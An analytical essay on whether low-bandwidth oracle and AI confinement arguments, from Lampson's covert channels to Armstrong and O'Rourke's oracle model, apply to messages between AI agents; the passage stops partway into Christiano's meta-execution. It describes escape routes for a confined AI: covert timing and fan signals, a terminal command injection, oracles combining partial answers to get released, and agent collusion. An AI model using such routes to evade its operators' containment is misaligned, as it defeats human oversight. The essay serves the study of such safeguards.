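# Do arguments for low-bandwidth oracles and AI confinement apply to messages between AI agents?

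## What is the argument for letting an AI answer in only a few bits?

A low-bandwidth oracle is an AI that can only answer questions and must pick each answer from a short list its operators fixed in advance, which might hold only "yes" and "no". Writers on AI safety have discussed such designs since about 2012, for use with a system that may be far more capable than the people questioning it and whose aims they cannot check. If such a system could write freely, it could deceive, bribe or threaten its reader, or hide instructions in its text. Restricting it to "yes" or "no" leaves it hardly any room to do so.

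The idea is a form of confinement, which means running a program so that it can pass information only to recipients its operators allow. Computer scientists began studying confinement in the early 1970s, for ordinary programs on shared computers. They and later writers on AI mostly considered one untrusted program and one party outside it. AI agents, in contrast, can work in groups. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and exchanges messages with other programs or models. Several agents can share a job and coordinate almost entirely by message, so one possible safeguard is to keep those messages short. Whether this works depends on whether the assumptions behind the original argument hold for groups of agents.

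### Counting what a message can carry

A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. A choice among *n* equally likely possibilities carries log₂ *n* bits, so a yes/no answer carries one bit, a choice from eight options carries three, and a choice from a thousand carries just under ten. If some answers are likelier than others, the average is lower, so log₂ *n* is the maximum average. A channel is any means by which one party's actions can affect what another party observes, and its capacity is the most information it can reliably carry, per use or per second. The sender is the agent that writes a message, and the receiver is the agent or person that reads it.

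A good part of the practical appeal of short answers is that the operators can check every message the system could send before it sends one. Anyone can check a list of eight possible answers. A 500-character message in ordinary prose, stored at eight bits per character, takes up 4,000 bits. Most of the 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible strings are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a person could check beforehand.

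A typed message falls between prose and a bare "yes". It consists only of fields with fixed kinds of value, such as a number, true/false or a choice from a list. A schema is the written rule that specifies which fields and values may appear. A schema with one true/false field, one choice from eight options and one whole number from 0 to 255 allows 4,096 different messages, so each carries at most 1 + 3 + 8 = 12 bits. Adding a free-text "comments" field removes that ceiling, and the message is no longer typed in this sense. A typed message can still be large, since a schema with a hundred 64-bit number fields allows up to 6,400 bits. A message limit is a cap on how many bits one agent may send another, per message or per period.

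### Lampson's confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson named the confinement problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. Operating systems of the time could already keep the service away from files it didn't need, but the customer had to give it some data to work on, and the service might pass that data to the program's owner. Such a leak will usually leave no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong outputs.

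Some of the leaks that Lampson listed are obvious. The service can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner's program a message. Other leaks are less obvious. Some systems, for instance, don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The service can open a file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by checking whether its own attempt to open the file fails. The two programs use two more files to signal when they have set or read a bit. The service can send any amount of data this way without writing a character anywhere. It can also alternate between calculation and disk access, which changes the speed of the whole system, and the owner's program can detect those changes. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a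 suitable code will still get the data through reliably as long as the service has some effect on the system.

Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are places that the supervisor (the controlling part of the operating system) maintains, where the service can write and an unconfined program can read. The file trick belongs here, because whether a file is open is itself a stored fact. For a group of agents the equivalent is shared state, meaning files, memory or records that several of them can read and write.
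- Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, a copy of which has to reach the owner.
- Covert channels are things nobody meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the system or the timing of an event.

To close them, Lampson first required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. Total isolation, under which the program calls no other program, is then enough to guarantee confinement. Lampson admitted that this is quite impractical, since even reading a file involves the supervisor. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets the confined program call others as long as each is either trusted or confined too. The supervisor can't run under confinement, so the customer has to trust it.

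Under the masking rule, the caller determines everything the confined program puts into the legitimate and covert channels, including the customer's bill. Lampson compared this to an industrial purchase order, where the seller publishes the terms, the buyer works out the sum, and the seller can turn the job down. The last rule, enforcement, requires the supervisor to make the program's behaviour match what the caller specified. The supervisor might slow the program down, or generate pointless disk accesses so that the load looks the same whatever the data.

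These measures can be demanding, and the end of Lampson's note mentions an easier alternative for a customer willing to accept some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels. The note takes a similar approach to the bill earlier on. Restricting the bill's format limits it to carrying a few bits or a few tens of bits, whereas reducing that to zero takes much more drastic measures. The low-bandwidth oracle descends from this idea of making a channel that can't be closed so narrow that whatever gets through doesn't matter.

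The harm at issue changed when the idea moved to AI. Lampson was worried about secrecy, where the loss grows roughly with the number of bits that escape. A thief who gets ten bits of a million-bit customer file usually learns very little, although a single bit can reveal whether a merger will go ahead. Writers on AI worry about what a message does to the person who reads it, and there is no reason for that effect to grow in proportion to the message's length. A one-word false alarm can empty a theatre. Lampson also assumed a receiver, the service's owner, who wants the data and has agreed a code with the sender, whereas the reader of an oracle's answers has made no such agreement.

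### From programs to oracles

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied Lampson's rules to AI largely unchanged. In *The AI containment problem*, he restates them as laws of confinement and adds another covert channel: an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to signal in Morse code. Total isolation is no more practical for an AI than it was for Lampson's service, though for a simpler reason. As the philosopher David Chalmers had pointed out, an AI is useless to us unless it affects us in some way, and observing it at all lets some information out, so the question is how much to let through.

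Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle, which they defined as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. One of their proposals was to let it reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that each reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. They conceded two weaknesses. The first is that a series of replies can carry much more, since twenty of them can take about 3.5 billion different forms, which is ample for a message. The second is that even a single answer can steer people, because the question supplies its meaning. If a regulator asks whether a drug is safe and the oracle replies "yes", the drug goes to patients.

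The three also considered resetting the oracle after each run, a version of Lampson's rule against memory, but they saw many ways around it. Another check was to slip in questions whose answers the operators already knew, to catch the oracle lying. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) went further and proposed restricting the questions as well as the answers. People may ask the AI only "safe questions", meaning questions they could answer themselves given enough time. The paper's example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. If the AI picks badly, the cure arrives three years late, which could also have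 happened if the scientist had tossed a coin. The answer fits in one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a panel of experts can vet the question before the AI sees it.

The requirement of even odds matters because it prevents the AI from pulling the scientist well away from what they would otherwise have done. If the scientist had been 95% confident in the first cure, an AI that named the second would be doing exactly that. At even odds neither answer can, so the AI can do no worse than an unlucky coin flip.

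One objection is that such questions are hard to find. People must be able to work out the answer but have no idea yet what it will be. Questions about what to try first meet both conditions, as the cancer example shows, but most of what anyone would want from a superintelligent adviser does not. The benefit of asking what to try first is the time saved. The odds are also even only as far as the scientist knows. The AI may know that both cures work and that one of them will lead, in a way nobody has thought of, to a world it prefers. A panel of experts can confirm only that they themselves see no difference between the options.

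The protocol can also fail gradually. If an oracle keeps giving excellent one-bit answers, its owners have a reason to want longer ones, and they may relax the rules little by little even if the oracle never asks them to. Yampolskiy's stated hope was to delay the harm while people got some benefit from the system, and he did not promise permanent safety.

### What the restriction buys, and what it costs

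The main reason to question a dangerous AI is to test it. James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Yampolskiy argued in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that prudent developers would test an AI of human level or above extensively before using it, and testing requires a safe way to observe what the AI does. A set of talk slides with the same title, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, lists "information-theoretic containment" as the strictest possible policy. Under this policy, the AI answers only a small number of multiple-choice questions, because with only a few bits of output "there's no room to hide messages or tricks".

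Some of the tricks in those slides target software rather than people. Software processes text before displaying it, and it treats some sequences of characters as commands. One flaw in xterm, a common terminal program on Unix systems, let a piece of text set the window's title and then make the terminal type that title back as if the user had entered it, which was enough to run any command. A system that can only choose an option from a menu cannot send those characters. This second benefit holds even if the human reader is immune to persuasion.

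*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) grades containment methods as light, medium or heavy. It classes limiting an AI to a small number of yes/no questions as heavy, the grade meant to hold against a superintelligence, along with measures such as building the data centre somewhere very inaccessible. The answers are also "securely shuffled" before anyone sees them, presumably so that the AI cannot encode a message in their order. Babcock and colleagues did not expect many developers to accept such handicaps, because they thought heavy containment would make whoever used it fall behind in a race between laboratories.

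### The formal version

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, later developed the idea into an explicit model with Xavier O'Rourke. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes the worst case, an oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent and cares only about its reward. When asked a question, the oracle chooses one output from a set {*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*}. Most of these outputs just end the episode, but *e* is a message that eventually gets the oracle released, and release brings the highest reward available. Any intelligent oracle will therefore choose *e*.

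A low-bandwidth oracle receives a list *L* = {*l*₁, …, *l*ₘ} of allowable answers, none of which leads to escape, and picks the one with the highest reward. The design does not try to remove the oracle's incentive to escape.

Safety therefore depends on how the operators draw up *L*, and Armstrong and O'Rourke described two ways to do it. The operators can choose the answers themselves, as with a list of companies on a stock exchange. Or, if they want the oracle to be able to express anything, they can estimate *K*, the size of the smallest harmful message, and allow every message shorter than *K*. A hand-picked list is safe because somebody has considered each entry, so in principle it could run to a million entries, or 20 bits, without becoming less safe. The length limit is safe only if the estimate of *K* is right, and Armstrong and O'Rourke offered no procedure for making that estimate.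 It is not clear that one exists, since the size of the smallest harmful message depends on who reads it and what they have already decided to do in response.

The third part of the design is the reward. It has to be episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer and not at all about the state of the world many questions later. Suppose the operators ask which of the companies in *L* will have the best-performing shares over the coming week. At the end of the week they pay the oracle

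R(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank of the company it named. With ten companies the best choice earns 1, the third best earns about 0.78 and the worst earns nothing. Then the episode closes. Without that cut-off, an oracle could give a series of answers that are each harmless and that together bring about its escape. (Armstrong and O'Rourke noted that the same trouble can return when several oracles each answer part of one question.)

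The list limits what the oracle can say, regardless of its goals. The episodic reward doesn't stop the oracle from building up a message over many answers, but it removes the incentive to do so. If training produced a system whose goals extended to later episodes, the list would still limit each answer, but nothing would stop the system from building up a message across them.

Another difficulty is that a forecast can bring about what it predicts, however short the answer is. If investors hear that the oracle has named a company, they may buy its shares and push up the price. In a toy model from the same paper, a company that would have made a profit of 6 makes 7.8 once the oracle has publicly predicted 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions that are "top answer preserving", where the answer that would have been best if the oracle had stayed silent is still the best after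 it has spoken. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because the oracle is then choosing the outcome, and it needs only one bit to choose between two.

### What the argument takes for granted

Put together, these proposals need five things to be true.

1. **No allowed answer is dangerous alone.** This is a claim about what people or machines will do on receiving each answer, much more than about the words in it. "Yes" is harmless in reply to a question about the weather. If a program opens a floodgate whenever it receives "yes", the same bit is an action. Whoever draws up the list has to know what each entry will set off.

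2. **Answers do not combine.** Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw that throttled answers accumulate, and Armstrong and O'Rourke relied on episodic reward to take away the motive for exploiting this. What the operators need to be safe is the transcript, the full sequence of messages exchanged over a period, and a check on single messages does not establish that. With more than one AI, collusion becomes possible too: agents working together towards an end that those who run them did not set.

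3. **The receiver is not moved by so short a message.** People have talked others into "releasing" them in role-plays where one player takes the part of a boxed AI, but those players could hold a conversation. The argument supposes that a person who sees one word from a menu will stay unmoved. It was not made with language models in mind as receivers, and these have a weakness of their own in prompt injection, where text placed in a model's input makes it follow someone else's instructions.

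4. **The danger is something a sender must transmit.** In every version so far there is a harmful message, such as *e*, which the untrusted system already has and wants to get out. Narrowing the channel keeps it in. That does nothing obvious against an emergent aim, a stable direction in a group's behaviour that no member was given and no message states. If the harm is not in any message to begin with, there may be nothing for the limit to block.

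5. **Nothing leaves by another route.** Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed perfect confinement, so that the oracle affects the world only through its answers. Lampson's note is largely a catalogue of the ways such an assumption fails. A one-bit answer that can arrive early or late carries more than one bit to anyone with a clock.

When one oracle answers one person, there is a single channel to guard, and the person can stop and think before asking the next question. In a network of agents, each agent is both an untrusted sender and a receiver that may act immediately on what it reads, and messages can circulate many times before any person sees one.

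## What does a limit of a few bits guarantee, and does the guarantee survive many messages?

The case for short messages comes down to a little arithmetic. Suppose a limit of *b* bits leaves the sender *n* = 2ᵇ messages to choose from. For each message *m*, let *p*(*m*) be the chance that a disaster follows if the receiver gets *m*. This chance depends on what the receiver will do next as well as on the message. Now suppose someone picks a message blindly, with every message equally likely. The chance of disaster is then the average of the individual chances:

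*q* = (*p*(*m*₁) + *p*(*m*₂) + … + *p*(*m*ₙ)) / *n*

Multiplying both sides by *n* shows that the individual chances add up to 2ᵇ × *q*. Since none of them is negative, the largest can't exceed this sum. So a sender who knows which message is worst and sends it causes a disaster with probability at most 2ᵇ × *q*.

The bound does not depend on the sender's intelligence or goals, so it holds both for a superintelligence that is trying to escape and for agents that slide into sending the worst message without anyone intending it. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because if only one message is dangerous, a sender that chooses it reaches 2ᵇ × *q* exactly.

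Suppose *q* is one in a million. With 5 bits there are 32 possible messages, and the bound is about 0.00003. With 10 bits there are 1,024 messages, and the bound is about 0.001. A 12-bit schema allows 4,096 messages, and the bound is about 0.004. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 messages, and the bound is about 1.05, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

It fails at that point because the sum of the chances is also the expected number of messages on the list that would cause a disaster. While that number is far below one, the operators can be fairly confident that the list contains no such message. A 20-bit list could contain one message that is certain to cause a disaster and still have a *q* of about one in a million, but on a 5-bit list one such message would make *q* at least 1/32. So anyone who puts *q* at one in a million for a 5-bit list has already claimed that all 32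 messages are close to harmless.

The difficulty is finding *q*. Operators relying on testing alone would have to send about three million random messages without a disaster, in conditions realistic enough for one to happen, to be 95% confident that *q* is below one in a million. For a list of 32 entries, it is easier to think about each entry in turn, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested. The bound is most useful for lists too long to go through by hand but with far fewer than 1/*q* entries.

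### Quantilizers and leaked secrets

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, found the same kind of factor while working on a different problem, how an AI should choose actions. An AI that always takes the action with the highest score can do great damage if the score leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top few per cent of a reference distribution. That distribution might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

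Taylor showed that if costs are never negative, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of picking from the reference distribution directly. This is because narrowing the choice to the top tenth makes any one action at most ten times as likely as before. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. A sender who picks its favourite from 32 equally weighted messages does the same as a quantilizer set to the top 1/32, so the factor is 32.

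A quantilizer is safe only if the random choice inside the AI works as designed, so operators have to trust that it does. A message limit is imposed from outside the AI, so it applies whatever the sender computes.

As MIRI pointed out, a quantilizer's safety depends strongly on how the designers specify the reference distribution, and the same is true for messages. An operator might have records of ordinary agents at work, but nobody has records of agents sending each other messages picked uniformly at random. Suppose disasters follow ordinary messages with probability *q*′, and ordinary agents send message *m* a fraction γ(*m*) of the time. The argument above then gives *p*(*m*) ≤ *q*′/γ(*m*). This bound is reassuring for common messages. But for a message that ordinary agents send once in 10,000 times, the multiplier is 10,000, even if the list has only 32 entries, so a hostile sender has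 strong reason to look for harmful messages among the rare ones.

Research on leaked secrets has a matching result. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring a secret's exposure by an attacker's chance of guessing it correctly in one try. If a secret is equally likely to be any of *N* values and a program reveals one of 2ᵇ outputs, the attacker has one best guess for each output, and so can guess correctly for at most 2ᵇ values of the secret. The chance of success rises from 1/*N* to at most 2ᵇ/*N*. *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of Aarhus University lecture slides on Smith's work, gives the example of a program that copies the last 5 bits of a 32-bit secret into public view. An attacker's chance rises from one in 4.3 billion to one in 134 million, which is 32 times better but still very small.

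Smith proposed this measure because the older one, based on average information, can be badly wrong. Consider two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. The first outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the last 9 bits. By the older measure, the first program leaks about 8.2 bits and the second 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second leaves the attacker a one in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing it. By Smith's measure, the first leaks about 61 bits and the second 9.

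A message limit therefore has to cap the number of different messages an agent could send. An agent that reports "done" 999 times in a thousand, and otherwise sends a 64-bit number, conveys less than a tenth of a bit per message on average. A monitor that tracked only this average would detect nothing unusual, even though the agent can send any of 2⁶⁴ numbers at any time.

*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) restates a more general theorem. A message of *b* bits multiplies the attacker's expected gain by at most 2ᵇ, even if the attacker already knows something about the secret or needs only part of it.

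### One bit can be enough

An increase by a factor of 2ᵇ is reassuring only if the attacker's chance of success remains small. Alvim and colleagues illustrated this with a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals one user's password. The program multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 1,024, whether the goal is to guess the whole database or just one password, where any user will do. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible, but the chance of guessing one password rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

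The same thing happens with disasters. Suppose an agent uses a one-bit message to tell another agent which of two software libraries to install. Both work, but only the first agent knows that one has a security hole. A random choice would be the bad library half the time, so *q* is 1/2 and the bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The one-bit limit gives no protection here, because one of the two ordinary-looking answers is already dangerous.

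Security engineers met a version of this problem when they tried to decide how fast a covert channel could safely be. They usually measured capacity, which is a long-run rate, but *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) shows that a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message. In one example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the long-run rate, *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero, but a 4-bit message gets through without error in 15 units. Another zero-capacity channel in the paper carries 100 bits in the first instant and only noise after that.

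Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed that designers use a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. A system's designers would state how short a message could be and still matter, how quickly it would have to arrive, and how accurately. A ten-bit leak might be intolerable within a second but acceptable over a week, or the reverse if the secret keeps its value. Moskowitz and Kang left the numbers to whoever knew how sensitive the data was.

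The official standard of the time, the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computer systems (known as the Orange Book), set limits on the rate of covert channels. It described channels slower than one bit per second as "acceptable in most application environments". From security class B2 upwards, a system's design had to avoid storage channels faster than one bit per second, and its audit system had to be able to record the use of any faster than a tenth of a bit per second. The next class up, B3, applied the same limits to timing channels.

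Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, suspected that some covert channels were called "acceptable" only because nobody knew how to build a practical system without them. They asked how long a spy would have to wait for the answer to one classified yes-or-no question. If noise cuts a channel down to a millionth of a bit per second, the wait is almost twelve days. Their other channel delivers one answer about every seventeen minutes, with a 75% chance of being right. A spy who keeps asking the same question and believes the more frequent answer can be 99% sure after around five hours. In both examples, noise and delay postponed the leak but did not prevent it.

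Proctor and Neumann did allow that delay is sometimes enough. Tactical military data, for example, may lose its sensitivity before a slow channel can deliver it. Delay could also be enough for a group of agents if a harmful plan only works for a few minutes, or if someone is watching who can step in. But they reasoned that if one crucial answer would compromise the system, either that answer must stop mattering within a split second or every channel must be extremely slow.

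### Combining safe answers

The discussion so far has assumed a single message. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered what happens when the operators want more information than one short answer can give. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might run two oracles and ask the first for the first five bits of the answer and the second for the other five. Each oracle picks from the same list *L* of 32 safe entries. But the operators read a pair of entries, which comes from *L* × *L*, the set of all 32 × 32 = 1,024 ordered pairs. Even if every entry in *L* is safe, some pairs in *L* × *L* may not be, just as harmless words can be combined into a threat.

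The oracles also have an incentive to exploit this if the operators can't judge the first half of the answer until they have the second, because both rewards then depend on what happens after someone has read the whole answer. If the two halves together form a message that gets both oracles released, both receive more reward than they would have for an honest answer. They can coordinate without communicating beforehand if each can work out what the other will send, which two copies of the same model are well placed to do.

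Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to settle each answer before asking for the next. The operators run the first oracle, verify its half, reward it and shut it down before they start the second. This works best for questions that break down into small sub-questions, each with an answer the operators can check independently.

This helps because it leaves the oracles fewer choices. If there is one correct first half and the operators can recognise it, the first oracle earns its reward only by sending that half. The pair the operators eventually read therefore begins with the correct half, which leaves 32 possible pairs instead of 1,024. If the operators can also verify the second half before acting on it, only one pair is left. They still learn ten bits, but the oracles choose none of them. The danger comes from the bits a sender is free to choose, so verification can reduce it without shortening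 the answer.

Armstrong later offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, and the rules in *Contest* (2019) reflected this caution. Entrants could run an oracle only once per episode, and anyone who wanted to use several oracles on the same problem had to justify why that would work.

The remedy suits some of the tasks that agents do. An agent that fixes a bug can run the program's tests on the fix before anyone asks it for another, and a proof checker can accept or reject each step of a mathematical proof. The remedy doesn't suit tasks whose results are slow or difficult to check. If an agent recommends one design for a large system over another, it may be months before anyone finds out whether the recommendation was right. When an agent judges how far to trust a source, or which of five leads to follow, usually nobody can verify the answer without redoing the work.

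Even a good test can leave the sender some freedom. If eight different fixes all pass, the agent can send 3 bits through its choice of fix. Almost any test of whether the program runs would still let the agent choose between the two software libraries. Systems that verify each message before admitting it to the group have the same problem whenever several messages would pass.

Agents also tend to ask each other for help in the middle of a task, so one agent may answer part of a question while the main question is still open. One commenter on *Contest* tentatively raised the concern that an oracle in this position might answer a sub-question in whatever way made the main question easier to predict, even if another answer would be more accurate. Another commenter replied that an oracle rewarded on each question separately would have no reason to do this. That reply assumes each sub-answer can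 be scored by itself, so the concern is strongest where answers are hardest to verify.

### A hundred agents for one hour

If 100 agents each send ten 5-bit messages an hour, together they send 1,000 messages, or 5,000 bits, an hour. Each agent may read only a few of these messages, but what it reads affects what it sends. An early message can therefore influence agents that never saw it, so the bound has to cover the whole transcript.

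If *q* is still one in a million, the bound fails at the fourth message, when the total reaches 20 bits. At 1,000 messages an hour, that takes about 15 seconds. For the bound to be useful for the full hour, *q* would have to be below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in 10¹⁵⁰⁵. No test could establish a figure that small, and it is hard to see what argument could. Stored as ordinary text, 5,000 bits is 625 characters, enough for a detailed set of instructions.

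The Orange Book's thresholds can be applied here for comparison, although they were meant for covert channels and these messages are in the open. Each agent sends 50 bits an hour, or about 0.014 bits per second, far below even the rate at which a system had to be able to keep an audit record. An inspector who measured the agents one by one would therefore pass all of them, even though the group as a whole sends about 1.4 bits per second, which is above the higher threshold.

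All this assumes that *q* stays the same as the transcript gets longer, and there is no general reason why it should. For example, *q* can rise if the only harmful content is one particular 20-bit string. No single 5-bit message can contain that string, so *q* for one message is zero. For a transcript of four messages, *q* is one in 1,048,576, and a sender who controls all four can cause the disaster with certainty. *q* can also fall, since a receiver may well ignore a long run of random codes that make no sense together. But the bound still grows unless *q* halves with every extra bit, which would mean that the number of harmful transcripts stays the same while the number of possible transcripts doubles. That might be true for receivers that discard nearly everything, but it would need a separate argument for agents that act on what they read.

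MIRI reported the corresponding weakness in quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% in each of ten rounds, each choice is at most ten times likelier than under the reference distribution, but the whole sequence can be ten billion times likelier, so a series of fairly ordinary steps can add up to something no ordinary person would do.

Some results on leaks suggest that risk can build up more slowly. A theorem in *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) compares two versions of a system that hide different things. Suppose that an observer's views of the two versions in session *j* differ by at most ε*ⱼ* in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the versions give to any event. Then the observer's advantage in telling the versions apart over many sessions is at most the sum of the ε*ⱼ*. The proof switches one session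 at a time from the first version to the second and adds up the changes.

The same steps work for disasters. Suppose that sending the worst allowed message instead of a harmless default raises the chance of eventual disaster by at most one in a million, whatever went before, provided that only harmless messages follow. Then 1,000 messages raise it by at most one in a thousand. The limit on the added risk grows in proportion to the number of messages instead of exponentially, which would make an hour of messages look quite safe.

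The theorem applies only if each session's leak is small "whatever went before", meaning given every possible earlier transcript. Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles violate this kind of condition, because the second half of a dangerous message is harmless by itself but dangerous once the first half has arrived. A cap on bits does not guarantee the condition, so operators would have to establish it some other way, such as by checking each answer together with what the agents have already received.

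Other composition results make assumptions that don't hold for agents. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) derives limits on how much a whole system leaks from how much its parts leak. It applies the method to Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it along a chain of users. On a mobile network the chains keep breaking, so users have to run the protocol again, and each repetition leaks more about the sender. The full description of the system grows exponentially with the number of repetitions, so working from the parts saves much computation. But the method assumes that, given the inputs, the outcome of one part doesn't influence the outcome of another, whereas agents that read each other's messages do influence each other. The crude 2ᵇ bound doesn't need this assumption because it counts whole transcripts,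 but for the same reason it soon becomes too loose to be useful as messages accumulate.

An attacker can also adapt, choosing each question based on the last answer. Fixing all the questions in advance prevents this and may slow the attacker down, but it doesn't limit the total leak. In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni found that, under mild conditions, a fixed sequence of questions can do as well as an adaptive one if it is longer by a factor of at most the number of questions available. With eight possible questions, for example, a fixed sequence of at most eighty can do as well as ten chosen adaptively.

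### Resets and separate groups

The exponential growth comes from messages that combine, so an obvious response is to stop them combining. If every agent loses its memory after each message and nothing else carries over, each message starts a new episode with its own bound of 2⁵ × *q*. The chance that at least one episode ends in disaster is at most the sum of these bounds, which for a thousand messages is 1,000 × 0.000032, or about 0.03.

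For the 5,000 bits that the hundred agents send in an hour, with *q* at one in a million for every episode, the figures are:

| Bits between resets | Episodes in the hour | Bound for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | about 0.03 |
| 10 | 500 | about 0.5 |
| 20 | 250 | above 1 |
| 5,000 (no reset) | 1 | above 1 |

Resets restore the guarantee only if they are very frequent, and even then it weakens over time. At 0.03 an hour, the bound passes 1 in less than a day and a half. With a *q* of one in a billion, the rate in the top row would fall to about 0.00003 an hour, and the operators would have a few years before the bound reached 1.

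Early writers on oracles could propose wiping the oracle's memory, but the person reading its answers would still remember all of them. When the receiver is another agent, operators can wipe the memories of both sender and receiver. But the reset has to be complete. If an agent writes its conclusions to a file before the reset and another agent opens the file afterwards, the file combines information from separate messages. Most useful work leaves something behind, such as a half-finished program, and an agent whose memory and files were wiped after every five bits would know little about the task it was working on.

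Splitting the agents into isolated groups helps less than it might seem. With ten groups of ten agents, each group exchanges 500 bits an hour, and a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ makes the bound as useless as 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ does. To keep the bound at 0.001 per group, each group could exchange only 10 bits, or two messages, before a reset. Isolation replaces one large exponent with several smaller ones and adds up the resulting bounds, so it helps only if the smaller exponents are very small.

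The problem of *L* × *L* also returns at the top of the organisation if a person or a coordinating agent reads the output of all ten groups, because that reader receives a combination that nobody checked. The operators can reduce the problem by verifying each group's output before the reader sees the next. They can also give the groups unrelated tasks, so that no one needs to combine the outputs, but then they are hardly running one group of cooperating agents.

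### When the bound runs out

A bound above 1 is not evidence that anything will go wrong. Suppose the hundred agents only send each other temperature readings in 5-bit codes, and a program plots the readings on a chart. They pass 20 bits after 15 seconds like any other group, but that is no reason to expect a catastrophe. The bound fails because it covers every transcript the agents could produce and assumes that they will produce the worst one. To do this deliberately, they would have to know which transcript that is, agree on it, and each send the right part at the right time. We would need experiments to find out whether agents can coordinate this way with one-bit signals, because we can't work it out from the arithmetic.

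Below about 15 bits, with *q* at one in a million, the operators could say that a disaster was unlikely even if the sender was hostile and far more intelligent than they were. Beyond that point they lose this assurance and need to know something about the agents themselves: what they tend to do with the messages they receive, whether they act together against their instructions, and how often someone would notice. An operator who has watched similar agents exchange millions of messages without harm has good evidence about those agents under those conditions. That record is much weaker evidence about agents that behave well until they have a reason not to, which are the systems Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the low-bandwidth oracle for.

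## Has anyone designed a group of cooperating AIs that exchange only short messages?

The fullest design of this kind is part of iterated amplification, a way of training AI that Paul Christiano worked on at OpenAI. Christiano and Amodei describe its purpose as training AI on tasks too hard for people to perform or judge directly. A person answers hard questions with help from many copies of an AI assistant, each doing part of the work. A new assistant then learns to give the whole group's answers, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new assistant.

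In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders pointed out that people had two versions of this in mind. In "high-bandwidth oversight", each member of the group can spend between fifteen minutes and a day reading as much of the material as it can. In "low-bandwidth oversight", a member may receive only inputs from a finite set, and these include both its initial question and the answers it gets back. Saunders found the second version in Christiano's post *Universality and security amplification*, and concluded that it was the one Christiano thought most likely to work.

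Restricting an oracle to a list of answers protects the reader from an untrusted sender. Christiano instead started with group members he trusted and wanted to keep out any message that would change them.

### A paragraph that nobody reads in full

In meta-execution, Christiano's procedure for dividing up the work, a message contains a little text and some pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages. A member can pass a pointer on without opening it, so it can handle a long document without reading any of it.

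Suppose the group has to decide whether a three-sentence paragraph from a film review is favourable. One of the sentences is "The plot is thin, but the cast rescues it."

1. The first member receives the question and a label for the paragraph. It asks for the paragraph to be cut into sentences, and gets back three labels, *A*, *B* and *C*.
2. It sends each label to a fresh copy of itself, with the question "Does this sentence praise the film, criticise it or do neither?"
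3. The member holding *A* has the sentence cut at "but" and sends each half to another copy. One copy reads "The plot is thin" and replies "criticise". The other reads "the cast rescues it" and replies "praise".
4. The member holding *A* now has "criticise, but, praise" in front of it. What follows "but" usually counts for more, so it replies "praise".
5. The first member receives "praise", "neither" and "praise", and answers that the paragraph is favourable.

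No member has read more than four words of the review, and each verdict carries at most 1.6 bits.

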